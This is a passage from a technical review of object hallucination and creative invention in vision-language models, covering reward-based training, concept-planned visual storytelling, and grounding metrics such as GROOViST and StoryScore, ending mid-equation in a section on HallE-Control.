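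Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also add a vector, but only at steps where the model seems to be relying less on the image, and more readily when it is uncertain about the next word. They report that caption length fell from 96.1 to 87.6 words. The share of captions with an absent object fell by 45%, from 53.0% to 29.0%, while the share of mentions that were wrong fell by only 11%, from 15.3% to 13.6%.

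That gap suggests the captions named fewer objects, since they were only 9% shorter. The researchers' method beat a simpler version that ignores uncertainty by 3.0 points when both were limited to 512 tokens, but by only 0.5 when both were limited to 64, so taking uncertainty into account helps almost entirely in the later part of long captions. The researchers recommend that future tests also measure coverage.

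### Rewarding the objects a model names

Training may make models name fewer real objects because nothing rewards them for naming more. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a reward using SCAPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes descriptions, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole description, so a single false object can count against every correct one around it. SCAPO splits the text into short parts and scores each separately:

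- A part with any hallucinated object gets a penalty.
- A part that names no objects gets a small penalty, which discourages empty phrases.
- Any other part gets a reward for each real object it names for the first time, and a smaller one for repeats.

Suppose a description reads "A dog runs across the grass with a ball in its mouth, while a man watches from a bench", but the image contains no man or bench. Training rewards the first part and penalizes the second, and neither signal affects the other.

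The scores require a complete list of what is and isn't in each training image. Long and colleagues chose 160 kinds of object that their model often mentioned, had a larger model judge whether each was present in 5,000 COCO images, and checked samples by hand until they found no more errors.

After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model than LLaVA-1.5, increased its coverage on AMBER from 64.0% to 73.2%, while its share of wrong objects barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. It therefore named more real objects without losing accuracy. Some of the gain may come from longer captions, but extra length does no harm if the additional objects are real.

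Three ordinary forms of reinforcement learning with the same labels scored lower than the original model on AMBER's combined measure of accuracy and coverage. The original model scored 76.5 and SCAPO 82.8, while DAPO, the weakest of the three ordinary forms, scored 61.1. Unless its error rate rose, DAPO's coverage must have fallen to about 45%. Standard DPO scored 77.7, slightly above the original model, so preference optimization doesn't always lower this score. But DPO reduced accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 83.9% to 71.8%.

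The choice of labels mattered as much as the scoring. Long and colleagues also trained a version of SCAPO with only the standard COCO labels:

| Labels used in training | Coverage of COCO labels | Coverage of the 160 labels | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% | 50.5% | 64.0% |
| COCO labels | 78.8% | 52.0% | 66.1% |
| The 160 labels | 73.7% | 69.6% | 73.2% |

With the COCO labels, the model learned to name many more of the objects on the COCO list but hardly any more of the others. A developer who measured coverage on COCO alone would have chosen this version, although it left out almost half of the objects on the wider list.

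## Stories planned from a concept detector's output

A caption should mention only people and objects that are in the photo, but a story usually needs a few that are not. One way to supply them is to run the detector before writing and use its labels as ideas for what to include, rather than to decide what to filter out. Researchers developed this approach for visual storytelling, the task of writing a single story about a series of images.

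### Five photos, five sentences

Most studies of visual storytelling report results on VIST, a dataset from 2016, according to the survey *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2025). VIST contains about 210,000 photos from some 10,000 Flickr albums. Each of its roughly 50,000 stories covers five photos from one album, usually with one sentence per photo.

*VIST-GPT* (Gado, Taliee and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical example. The photos show a snowed-in street, and the story is about Steve, whose car is buried on a day when he has an appointment. Some neighbours help him dig, but they don't get the car out and he has to cancel. No detector could find the appointment in the photos, but it is Steve's reason for digging, and the story ends when he cancels it.

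Two people can write very different stories about the same photos, so comparing a model's story with a human one is a poor test. The paper that introduced VIST tested two standard scores that count matching words, and the better one had a correlation of only 0.22 with human ratings.

### From ten labels to a plan

In 2021, Chen, Huang and colleagues published a system that plans a story from a detector's labels, in *Commonsense Knowledge Aware Concept Selection For Diverse and Informative Visual Storytelling*. It has five steps:

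1. Clarifai, a commercial concept detector with a vocabulary of 11,000 concepts, returns its top ten labels for each photo.
2. A program looks up each label in ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday concepts, and collects the related ones. There are usually more than 500.
3. The program drops concepts that occur fewer than five times in the training stories, and those that never occur together with the original labels. If too many remain, it picks a fixed number at random.
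4. A neural network scores the remaining candidates, and the program selects a group that fit the photos and one another.
5. A text generator writes the story from the photos and the selected concepts.

No detector checks whether the added concepts are in the photos. For the fourth step, the network learns from stories people wrote, and a candidate concept counts as correct if it appears in the story. "Win" can therefore be correct for a photo of a ball game, even though a win isn't visible in the photo.

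The network gives each pair of concepts a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to belong in the same story. The program removes every link that scores below a threshold, τ, and looks for groups in which all the concepts are still linked to one another. Here are invented scores for four concepts:

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| crowd, win | 0.70 |
| bat, crowd | 0.60 |
| bat, win | 0.50 |
| win, party | 0.40 |
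| crowd, party | 0.35 |
| bat, party | 0.15 |

With τ at 0.65, only "crowd" and "win" stay linked, which gives the generator few concepts to build a story from. With τ at 0.10, all four concepts form one group, and the story may move from the game to a party that has nothing to do with the photos. With τ at 0.30, there are two groups, one with "bat", "crowd" and "win" and the other with "crowd", "win" and "party".

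To choose between groups, the program adds two averages:

score = average log of the pair scores + average log of the image scores

An image score measures how well a concept suits its photo. If the image scores are 0.6 for "bat", 0.5 for "crowd", 0.3 for "win" and 0.1 for "party", the first group scores −0.52 − 0.80 = −1.32 and the second −0.77 − 1.40 = −2.17, so the first group is selected. Both terms are averages, so a group doesn't score higher just because it is larger, and τ largely determines how many concepts the story gets.

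Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a high threshold makes stories unimaginative and a low one makes them irrelevant. Their program starts with the threshold τ at 0.3 and lowers it until it finds at least five groups of 7 to 15 concepts, or about one to three concepts per photo. Unlike the threshold in SSAV, which removes objects that a detector can't find, this one can keep a concept with no visual support if it goes well with the others.

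### More varied stories

The selected concepts matched those in human stories with an F-score of 42.99 out of 100. Random selection scored 2.56, and a version that generated concepts from the whole vocabulary instead of choosing among the candidates scored 24.96. Each set of photos had three to five human stories, and the test used whichever matched best. A concept counted as wrong if that story didn't use it, even if it was plainly visible in the photos, so the score doesn't measure how well the concepts are grounded.

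To measure variety, the researchers calculated what percentage of the four-word sequences in all of a system's stories were distinct. A system that keeps writing "we had a great time" gets a low score.

| Writer | Plan | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier end-to-end model | no | 31.02% |
| Small generator | yes | 54.11% |
| BART | no | 67.57% |
| BART | yes | 88.74% |
| People | – | 95.05% |

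BART is a language model from 2019, pretrained on a large amount of text. Planning added about 23 points with the small generator and 21 with BART, so the plan still helped with a better language model. The gap between the two generators is harder to interpret, because the small one searched for the most probable wording while BART picked words partly at random, which by itself makes text more varied.

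More varied stories can also be worse. When the researchers made the small generator's word choice more random, the share of distinct sequences rose, but readers ranked the stories lower. At the most random setting, the sentences were incomprehensible.

### What readers preferred

For a better test of quality, the researchers showed people pairs of stories about 200 sets of photos. Two people judged each pair on relevance to the photos, informativeness, logic and overall preference. Overall preference correlated with informativeness (0.47). Informativeness was almost uncorrelated with relevance (0.08) and logic (0.01).

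The 0.08 means that the more informative story of a pair was hardly more likely to be the more relevant one. It doesn't measure how much relevance mattered to people's overall choice, so these figures don't show that readers don't mind ungrounded content as long as a story is interesting. Informative details can also be grounded. For example, a story that mentions a skateboard in the image tells the reader more than one about a great day out.

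The votes on individual pairs are more useful. Each pair set a planned BART story against one from an earlier system that used related concepts but had no separate planning step. Some votes were ties.

| Judgment | Planned, with BART | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant | 28.8% | 33.6% |
| More informative | 62.5% | 18.8% |
| Better overall | 43.5% | 23.0% |

Readers clearly preferred the planned stories, but the small difference in relevance could be due to chance. This shows that readers can prefer a story that is no better grounded than its rival, but not how they would react to a glaring error. A direct test would give them two versions of one story, identical except that one mentions an object absent from the image.

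### A ball game under two filters

Chen and colleagues used the expanded concepts to plan stories, but a filter could use them too, as a more generous list of what a story may mention. An invented example shows what this would gain. A photo from a baseball game shows a batter hitting a ball, with nobody behind him and a crowd in the stands. The detector's ten labels are baseball, ball, bat, player, helmet, uniform, grass, crowd, stadium and game. Looking these up in a knowledge graph adds team, umpire, pitcher, fan, ticket and win. A model writes this story:

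> The batter hit the ball high over the grass. An umpire crouched behind him. Our team was losing by one. The batter's father had driven all night to see him play.

The filter checks people, groups and objects, treats "batter" as a kind of player, and deletes any sentence that names something not on its list.

| Entity | Role in the story | Ten labels only | With expanded concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
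| batter, ball, grass | in the photo | keep | keep |
| umpire | error | delete | keep |
| team | invention | delete | keep |
| father | invention | delete | delete |

With the ten labels alone, one sentence is left:

> The batter hit the ball high over the grass.

This is accurate, but it is a caption. With the expanded concepts, the reader gets more:

> The batter hit the ball high over the grass. An umpire crouched behind him. Our team was losing by one.

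The story mentions the score again, which gives the hit some importance. But it also brings back the umpire and places him in an empty part of the photo.

The expanded list allows anything that usually goes with a ball game, whether or not it is in the image. Language priors produce the same kind of predictable error, such as a fork beside a plate, so the list is least useful against the most common false objects. It also tends to exclude surprising inventions. The father is the most specific detail in the story, but the list excludes him because fathers have no special connection with baseball.

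A plan is less restrictive than either filter because the generator can depart from it. Chen and colleagues trained the generator to cope with imperfect plans by hiding 30% of the concepts and replacing another 20% with similar ones. The generator can write about a father who isn't in the plan, but nothing prevents it from adding an umpire too. In one error that Gado and colleagues report, the system with BART wrote that someone "looks amazing in her orange tree trunks" in a story for photos of skateboarders.

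### What people add to pictures

Human writers go well beyond both lists. *Envisioning Narrative Intelligence* (Halperin and Lukin, 2023) collected 100 stories from 73 people about 20 sets of three images. Half the sets came from VIST, and the other half from a robot's camera in a dim, unfinished building. The writers saw the images one at a time. They listed what was in each image and described the scene before continuing the story, so the study recorded what they observed separately from what they invented.

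The researchers found three ways of using an image, which some writers mixed within a story:

- Captioning describes what is visible, such as a trail covered in fallen leaves.
- Commenting adds a reasonable guess. One writer described three people on a path as friends on a Sunday hike, though nothing in the photo established the friendship or the day.
- Contriving adds something that the images don't suggest. In another story about the same walkers, a troll jumps out to discuss their car's extended warranty.

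A filter based on detected objects would probably accept the first two, since the people are there, and delete the troll. It would also miss most of the other additions, which were not objects. One story set in a library described the smell of old books and then an alarming silence. Many writers found the robot's images gloomy, and some wrote horror stories while others turned the building into a happy home.

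One writer listed and described a plant in a dark corner of an image, then left it out of the story, an omission that a coverage score would count as a failure. Another writer centred the story on the same plant. A construction crew takes it from job to job, calls it Diane and credits it with lifting the team's spirits. The plant never walks or talks, and it helps just by being there.

Halperin and Lukin take this as a sign of the limits writers keep to. Objects can take on new meanings, but they behave plausibly within the world of the story, and the plot keeps some connection to the scene and its mood. They contrast this with a story that Pix2Story, a Microsoft system, generated from a photo of a giraffe in front of a harbour. The story left out the giraffe and stated that there was "no sign of life". The troll is a bigger departure from its photo, but it leaves the walkers and the path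 as they were, while "no sign of life" contradicts what anyone can see. It may therefore be better to check a story for details that contradict the photo than for details that are absent from it.

The anthology can't show how common each approach is, because the researchers chose examples by close reading and didn't count them. They had also told the writers to be creative and have fun. VIST's writers, by contrast, saw all the photos at once and had to fit each into a sentence. One of their stories about the same walk mentions little besides the perfect weather and some picturesque overpasses. Chen and colleagues' system used stories written under those limits to learn which concepts to select, so it had few examples of invented characters such as trolls.

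Invented characters can also do harm. Several writers added lazy workmen to the empty building, and others added homeless people who might steal the tools. A filter would delete these characters because they aren't in the photos, but it would let the stereotype of the lazy workman through if a photo showed a workman.

### Storytelling models since 2025

Recent systems have mostly moved away from lists of ten labels. In *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling*, Passadakis, Song and Gatt (2025) use one model to write a caption for each photo and a second to turn the captions into a story. The two models can be trained separately, and the second needs no images.

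Ten people ranked stories from seven systems, including two versions of this system and Chen and colleagues' system with BART. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

| System | Grounding | Engagement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, then BART | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.37 |
| Captions, then T5 | 2.79 | 3.23 | 3.62 |
| Chen and colleagues, with BART | 3.52 | 2.98 | 3.19 |

The version with T5, another language model, ranked best for grounding, but readers liked its stories less than those of the 2021 system. Its stories were also much more repetitive than those of the other two. This is further evidence that grounding alone doesn't make a good story. However, only one judge rated the stories for each set of photos, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

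The best version did well on everything, which suggests that captions make a better plan than a list of concepts. A caption records who is doing what, while a list with "man", "dog" and "ball" doesn't show who has the ball. But the second model can't check the caption against the image. If the caption mentions a fork that isn't there, the story will include the fork. Any detail the caption leaves out is lost unless the second model happens to add it.

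Gado and colleagues built VIST-GPT and trained it on VIST. It processes all five photos together and writes the story directly, without a separate plan. On GROOViST, an automatic measure of how well a story's nouns match the images, it scored 0.996, compared with 0.865 for the 2021 system. But an earlier version with a looser prompt also scored well, at 0.940, and its story about the skateboarders contained little more than two friends going to the skatepark, doing tricks and having a great time. The final version, instructed to write one sentence for each photo, described a failed jump and a friend who then succeeded.

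*MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) also uses a knowledge graph. It attaches about 3.9 million images to nearly a million statements of everyday knowledge, so that a program can look for knowledge that resembles the photo as well as the words. To produce a story, the program builds a plan from the photos, finds a matching image for each point, and gives the plan and the matching images to LLaVA. A combined score for grounding, coherence and lack of repetition rose only from 82.2 to 83.5.

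Their example shows both the appeal and the risk of adding knowledge. A story about a farm visit generated without it consisted of sentences such as "We saw animals." The added knowledge brought in windmills, a brother and a picnic, but also "some pigs at the table".

Too much added knowledge can make a model worse, much as a low τ does. In a test on questions about images, Kim and colleagues gave four models all the knowledge they had retrieved, and accuracy fell for every model, including a drop from 71.6% to 70.0% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When a second program decided which kind of knowledge, if any, to add for each question, the Qwen model's accuracy rose to 72.6%. The test did not involve storytelling, and a story has more room for loosely related material than an answer does.

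A story can be wrong even when its plan includes the right people. *StoryMovie* (2026) points out that a model can identify every character in a film scene and still misjudge their relationships or emotions. The dataset therefore matches 1,757 stories about film scenes with the scripts and subtitles, which contain information missing from the images.

Current models still differ from people in what they add. *Tales of Morality* (2025) reports that models' stories about images put too much weight on caring for others and often lacked an emotional resolution, while human stories drew more evenly on different moral values. *Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model stories about sequences of film images. According to a summary of the study in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), people scored higher on every measure of coherence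 except how well the characters matched the images. When people and models worked from the same new prompt, the models came closer to people on some of the measures.

The human stories were also much less predictable. Several models calculated how unlikely each word in a text was, and all of them scored the human stories as more surprising than other models' stories. Part of this gap may exist because models learn from similar text, which makes one another's writing easier for them to predict. The ball-game example suggests another reason. The father who drove all night is harder to predict than an umpire, and a model that relies on what usually goes with a picture is more likely to write about the umpire.

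## Checking a finished story for unsupported entities: GROOViST and StoryScore

The ball-game story had two characters who weren't in the photo, an umpire and a father, but only the umpire was a mistake. When a check on a finished story flags a person or object missing from the source, it could likewise be a mistake or an acceptable invention. Researchers mostly use such checks to score whole stories and compare the systems that wrote them. GROOViST scores stories about photos, and StoryScore scores stories based on scientific papers. Both lower a story's score for mentioning things its source doesn't contain, so they can penalize acceptable inventions as well as mistakes.

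### From noun phrases to a score

Surikuchi, Pezzelle and Fernández (2023), in *GROOViST*, designed their measure for stories about a sequence of photos, such as those in VIST. The calculation has five steps:

1. A program extracts every noun phrase from the story, such as "handmade glass bottles".
2. CLIP compares each phrase with regions from all the photos, and the program keeps the highest similarity, *s*.
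3. The threshold, θ, is the average of these similarities over all phrases in the dataset. A phrase at or above θ scores *s*. A phrase below it gets a negative score, −(θ − *s*).
4. The program multiplies each score by a weight, *w*, for how concrete the words are, so "time" counts for less than "bottle". The weights come from ratings by people on a scale from 1 to 5.
5. It adds up the results and divides by the number of phrases, so a story doesn't score higher just because it is longer.

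The paper's main example is a story about a festival with unusual instruments, stalls selling clothes and glass bottles, sculptures that visitors could touch, and a record crowd. It scores 0.855 on a scale from −1 to 1, although some of its phrases count against it. Here is how that can happen, with three phrases from the story, invented numbers and a threshold of 0.24:

| Phrase | Best similarity | Weight | Contribution |
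|---|---|---|---|
| handmade glass bottles | 0.30 | 4.8 | 0.30 × 4.8 = 1.44 |
| the festival | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 × 4.0 = 1.00 |
| the biggest turn out | 0.19 | 2.2 | −0.05 × 2.2 = −0.11 |

The total is 2.33, and dividing by three gives 0.78. Scores calculated this way can exceed 1, so the researchers offer the tanh function to fit them to the scale from −1 to 1. Tanh turns 0.78 into 0.65.

In this example "the biggest turn out" counts against the story, since a photo can show a crowd but not that it is the biggest yet. The penalty is small, though. "The festival" only just passes the threshold, but it adds about nine times as much as "the biggest turn out" subtracts. If the similarity of "the festival" fell from 0.25 to 0.23, the story's score would drop from 0.78 to 0.43. If the similarity of "the biggest turn out" fell from 0.19 to 0.10, the score would drop only to 0.71. The score therefore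 depends much more on how many phrases pass the threshold than on how far the others fall below it.

The threshold is an average, so a large share of phrases will usually fall below it, even in a dataset where every story matches its photos closely. The same phrase could also count for a story in one dataset and against it in another. Surikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the dataset in this way.

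Weighting by concreteness reduces the penalty for some invented details. A story can mention luck or joy with little effect on its score, because these words have low weights. The father in the ball-game story can still lower the score, since "father" is a fairly concrete word. If "father" and "umpire" have similar weights and match the photo equally badly, they lower the score by the same amount. Metaphors can also cause false alarms. If a story describes the crowd as a sea of faces, "sea" has a high weight even though the sentence isn't about water, because the ratings apply to words regardless of how they are used.

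### Tests on stories by people

The main earlier measure of visual grounding was RoViST-VG. *RoViST* (Wang, Han and Poon, 2022) proposed it along with measures of coherence and repetition. RoViST-VG compares each noun with ten regions from each photo and gives more weight to rare words. This weighting can favor the wrong words. In a story about a wedding, "church" matched the photos better than "pic" did (0.266 compared with 0.232), but the weighting lowered the score for "church" and raised the score for "pic" because "pic" is rarer.

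Surikuchi and colleagues tested GROOViST and RoViST-VG on about 20,000 image sequences from three datasets. For each sequence, they compared the score of the original human-written story with the highest score among five random stories from the same dataset. A measure of grounding should score the original stories higher on average. GROOViST did, but RoViST-VG did not, and on VIST it scored the random stories higher.

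The formula for RoViST-VG may explain part of this failure:

score = log Σ exp(rarity × best similarity)

The sum covers all the nouns in the story and is not divided by their number, so a story with twice as many equally well-matched nouns scores higher by log 2, or 0.69. Taking the highest-scoring of five random stories would tend to select one with many nouns.

This test is easy to pass. A random story might describe a wedding when the photos show a skatepark, so nearly every phrase is wrong. The test doesn't show that GROOViST can detect a single umpire who isn't in the photos in an otherwise accurate story.

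A second test used 3,391 captions for single photos, each given the same rating by all three experts. It measured how well each metric agreed with the experts using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.414 for GROOViST and 0.019 for RoViST-VG, which is no better than chance. CLIPScore, which compares a whole caption with a whole image, had the highest correlation at 0.556, but it was designed for this task.

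The researchers also removed or replaced parts of GROOViST. The gap in the table is the average score of the original VIST stories minus that of the random ones.

| Version | Gap | Correlation with caption ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full measure | 0.413 | 0.414 |
| No penalty below the threshold | −0.071 | 0.289 |
| No weighting by concreteness | 0.127 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.025 | 0.461 |
| Weighting by rarity instead | 0.890 | 0.379 |
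| Single nouns instead of phrases | 0.260 | 0.410 |

The penalty is clearly important, because without it the random stories scored higher than the originals. The case for concreteness is weaker. Removing it shrank the gap between original and random stories, but the weights multiply every score by up to 5, so scores without them are smaller in general. Removing it also slightly raised the correlation with caption ratings. Concreteness weights did correlate better with those ratings than rarity weights, and Surikuchi and colleagues also prefer concreteness because concrete things are more likely to be visible.

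### Entities mentioned before their picture

When applied to a story, CLIPScore compares each sentence with its own photo. This goes wrong when the story mentions something before or after the photo that shows it. Surikuchi and colleagues give the example of a story that begins with people getting ready for the circus, which only appears in a later photo. Because the first photo shows no circus, a sentence-by-sentence check lowers the score.

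Good stories often refer to earlier or later photos, which helps connect the separate images. The survey *Natural Language Generation from Visual Events* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a person is missing from the middle images of a sequence but the text keeps mentioning that person. A caption-style check would count the person as hallucinated in every sentence for those middle images.

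GROOViST avoids this by comparing each phrase with every photo. To test this feature, the researchers had five volunteers from their institution rate how well 100 VIST stories matched their photos, on a scale from 1 to 4. For each sentence, they then counted the matches between its phrases and other photos in the sequence, and divided by the number of phrases. This ratio can exceed 1 because a phrase can match several other photos. It averaged at least 1 in 18% of the stories. On those stories, GROOViST agreed with the ratings better than CLIPScore did, though this result rests on only about 18 stories. CLIPScore agreed better on the rest.

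Searching all the photos also misses some errors. Suppose a dog appears only in the last of five photos, but the story's first sentence describes it asleep by the front door. GROOViST matches the dog to the last photo and counts it in the story's favor, even though the dog is out of place in the first sentence. Five photos also contain more regions than one photo that could match an absent object by chance.

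The ratings also showed that GROOViST depends on nouns. Among stories that people considered well grounded, its scores matched people's ratings more closely than CLIPScore's did when noun phrases made up a large share of the text. When noun phrases made up a small share, both measures matched the ratings poorly, and GROOViST was slightly worse. GROOViST has no way to check verbs, so if a story says a man is running but the photo shows him sitting, it can find the man but can't detect the error.

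### Scores for stories by models

All these stories were by people, and the 2023 study left a full test on model-written stories for later. Gado and colleagues have since used GROOViST to compare VIST-GPT with four earlier systems. Passadakis and colleagues scored the same four with RoViST-VG and also had people rank seven systems for grounding. The table combines the two studies, with 1 as the best possible rank:

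| System | GROOViST | RoViST-VG | Average rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with BART | 0.865 | 77.5 | 3.52 |
| KG-Story | 0.733 | 60.8 | 5.06 |
| AREL | 0.600 | 67.2 | 4.62 |
| GLAC Net | 0.516 | 63.4 | 4.45 |

Both measures and the human judges rank Chen and colleagues' system first, but GROOViST reverses the human order of the other three. The human ranks are close together and come from only 60 sets of photos, so the disagreement could be chance. It may also arise because GROOViST averages over phrases, which lets a story that names only a few things score well if they are visible, much as a short caption can do well on CHAIR. KG-Story wrote the shortest stories of the four and used the smallest share of nouns.

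RoViST-VG also differed from human judgments of the T5 version of the system built by Passadakis and colleagues. People, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all ranked this version first for grounding, but its RoViST-VG score was 73.3, lower than that of the system built by Chen and colleagues.

The highest score also isn't necessarily the best. Gado and colleagues present VIST-GPT's 0.996 as a strength. They also report how far each system's scores were from those of human stories, which implies that the human stories for the same photos scored about 0.93. The model therefore stayed closer to the photos than people did.

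Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024), in *Not (yet) the whole story*, argue that nobody has established how grounded a story should be. They therefore treat the human story for the same photos as the target. Their measure is the average difference between the model's and the human story's scores for grounding, coherence and repetition. It can penalize a model for describing the photos too literally. For one set of barbecue photos, BLIP-2 produced little more than a string of captions and scored 1.024 on GROOViST, while the human story scored 0.933.

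Of the existing models tested on VIST, LLaVA came closest to the human scores. Five people compared 100 of its stories with human ones. They preferred the human story in 46% of cases and LLaVA's in 17%, and judged the rest about equally good or bad. Some gave emotion and an overall narrative as reasons. Some also said they used their knowledge of the world to distinguish creative stories from hallucinated ones, which none of the three scores can do.

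Three pairs of stories from this study show the difficulty. In each pair, one story stays close to the photos and the other adds more content that isn't in them.

| Photos | Closer to the photos | GROOViST | Adds more | GROOViST | The five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dinner | guests admire the decorations and eat | 1.341 | a couple's first meal after their wedding | 0.815 | all preferred the couple |
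| A holiday party | a description of each image in turn | 1.576 | old and young co-workers sit apart but all stay until closing | 0.827 | all preferred the co-workers |
| Halloween | people carve and light pumpkins | 1.661 | a pumpkin takes revenge for its stolen seeds | 0.703 | four sided against the pumpkin |

In every pair, GROOViST scored the more inventive story much lower, at 42% to 61% of the other story's score. The judges welcomed the couple and the co-workers but mostly rejected the pumpkin. A developer therefore can't tell from a low score whether a story has gone wrong or has added something readers want. The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how often each case occurs. One judge also did not side against the pumpkin, and the instructions allowed stories to be imaginative "within reason", which people can interpret differently.

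In *On the Challenges in Evaluating Visually Grounded Stories* (2025), the same team, Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle, applied GROOViST to stories that three newer models, Qwen2.5-VL, DeepSeek-VL and LLaVA, wrote about sequences of film images. Qwen2.5-VL came closest to the human scores, mostly because of its grounding. In one sequence, a woman sits on a bed looking upset, and later there is a stack of money in a bag. The human writer explained that she had finally found a job and received an advance. Qwen2.5-VL wrote that a betrayal had upset her and that the money belonged to someone else. Both stories mention the money and both explanations are invented, so an entity check gives no basis for preferring either. The researchers conclude that it is still unclear how to separate creative expression from implausible hallucination.

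A system may also add entities based on background knowledge. *Natural Language Generation from Visual Events* gives the example of a system that detects an academic gown and adds a graduation ceremony to the story. This is a reasonable inference, but a check that can't find a ceremony in the image may treat it as a hallucination.

### Stories based on scientific papers

A story can also be based on a text. *VIS-Ground* (2026), a study of interactive video stories, separates stories that must follow a given plot from stories that must convey the facts in a source, such as a scientific paper. In the second kind, a writer can invent a character or a comparison as long as the facts stay correct.

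*Hallucination or Creativity* (Argese, Lisena and Troncy, 2026) describes a program that turns a scientific paper into a story for a particular type of reader, first planning the sections and then writing them. Because the source is text, a check can search it for words directly, with no risk of missing a partly hidden object as there is with an image. But a story for non-experts should replace technical terms and add comparisons, so much of its wording won't appear in the paper even when the content is right.

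The researchers ran several hallucination detectors on the same stories. The simplest treated every capitalized word as a possible entity and flagged those that weren't in the paper. It flagged "AI" when the paper only had "Artificial Intelligence", as well as plurals, possessives and figures of speech that the writer had capitalized for emphasis.

They then used spaCy, a language-processing program, to find only the names of people and organizations. This removed most of the noise and caught invented authors and institutions, but it could not detect wrong scientific claims, invented datasets or unsupported statements about cause and effect, because none of these is the name of a person or organization.

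MIRAGE, the next detector, rewrites a passage several times and treats any idea that disappears or changes as a hallucination. The method suits summaries, where the facts should stay the same in every rewrite, but it flagged analogies and simple rewordings in these stories. A rewrite can drop or replace an analogy without either version being false. For example, one version might compare a computer network to a postal service and the next to a system of roads.

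A language model can recognize a paraphrase, so the researchers also gave a model the whole paper and the story and asked it to list unsupported entities and wrong numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, missed some invented affiliations and itself hallucinated, flagging entities that were in the paper. GPT-5.1 came closer to human judgment but was too strict, labeling harmless background as hallucination because the paper didn't mention it. Both models now have more capable successors, which may make fewer plain mistakes but may not be less strict, because the background really is missing from the paper.

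### Hermes and flash memory

The last detector, a hybrid, extracted capitalized words, acronyms and numbers from the story and retrieved the sentences in the paper closest in meaning. It flagged a term if the term appeared in none of those sentences and the similarity was below a threshold.

Two passages from a single story show how the detector failed in both directions. The paper described HERMES, a system for dividing medical images into labeled regions. The story introduced the system by comparing it to Hermes, the swift messenger god of ancient Greece. The analogy made sense, but the detector flagged it, probably because a sentence about a Greek god resembles nothing in a paper on medical imaging.

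The same story described the method as "flash memory (FM)-based segmentation". In the paper, FM stands for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses. Flash memory is a kind of computer storage unrelated to the method, but the detector did not flag the phrase. The paper contains the acronym "FM", so a search for it could find a match even though the story gave it the wrong meaning.

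A lower similarity threshold would have produced fewer false alarms like Hermes but let more errors through, and a higher one would have done the opposite. Argese and colleagues found no setting that worked reliably. The detector never flags a term that appears in the retrieved sentences, so if they contained "FM", no threshold could have caught the error.

### Why the check on names counts for 10%

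Argese and colleagues kept the check on people and organizations for StoryScore, although it covers the fewest kinds of error of all the detectors, because invented authors and affiliations were the most frequent and disruptive hallucinations in their stories. The check also behaved consistently across papers, ran without a paid service and didn't penalize metaphors in the stories they inspected, though it could in others. It didn't flag the Greek god because the system in the paper has the same name and the program ignores capitals when it compares names. If the writer had chosen Apollo instead, and spaCy had recognized him as a person, the check would have counted him as invented.

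This part of the score is the share of the story's names that also appear in the paper. If a story names eight people and organizations and two of them aren't in the paper, it scores 0.75. The researchers limited this part's weight to 10% because it misses so many other errors. Those two names would therefore lower the total by only 0.025, and "flash memory" wouldn't lower it through this part.

The researchers compared the detectors qualitatively. They read the results for a sample of papers and looked for typical failures, but they didn't label the errors in a test set or count how many each detector caught. Their study therefore shows some ways each detector can fail, but not how often. They also set the weights in StoryScore by trial and inspection, and left a systematic comparison with human ratings for later.

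They applied StoryScore to 76 stories, comparing Qwen2.5 before and after extra training for this task:

| Component | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the paper's words used in the story | 30% | 0.390 | 0.472 |
| Similarity in meaning to the paper | 20% | 0.780 | 0.815 |
| Absence of leaked instructions | 20% | 0.011 | 1.000 |
| Match with the planned section titles | 10% | 0.990 | 0.998 |
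| Lack of repetition | 10% | 0.893 | 0.903 |
| Share of names found in the paper | 10% | 0.957 | 0.925 |
| StoryScore | | 0.560 | 0.787 |

StoryScore's most heavily weighted component is higher when a story uses the source paper's own words, which a writer explaining the work to a child would mostly avoid. Argese and colleagues acknowledge that this can put heavily simplified stories at a disadvantage.

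The total rose by 0.227, about 87% of which came from the trained model no longer copying parts of its instructions into the story. The share of names that weren't in the paper rose from 4.3% to 7.5%, but this lowered the total by only 0.003.

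## Keeping invention under control instead of deleting it

Some researchers have tried to control the content that such checks flag instead of removing it. They either let the user set how much a model adds or have the model mark the words that refer to something in the picture. How well this can work depends partly on whether invention and error come from the same processes inside a model, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have given conflicting results on that.

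### A dial for inferred objects

In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that some objects not visible in an image are worth mentioning. In one of their photos, a cat reaches a paw out from behind a door that hides the rest of its body. A robot that infers the cat is there can avoid pushing the door. LLaVA-1.5's caption mentioned a cat but described the whole animal standing on the floor and looking under the door.

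They suspected that models learn to guess because their training captions name objects too small or too well hidden for the image encoder to pick up. The model then learns to predict those objects from the surrounding words. To separate the two kinds of object, they built two sets of captions for COCO photos:

1. RAM, the tagging model from *Recognize Anything*, divided the annotated objects in each photo into those it found and those it missed.
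2. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 captions that used only the objects RAM had found.
3. Another 23,000 captions, taken from LLaVA's training data, kept all the objects but had square brackets around those RAM had missed.

The researchers then added one small matrix, W, to LLaVA and left the rest of the model unchanged. The matrix changes *e*, the vector that enters the output layer, to

e′ = e + εWe

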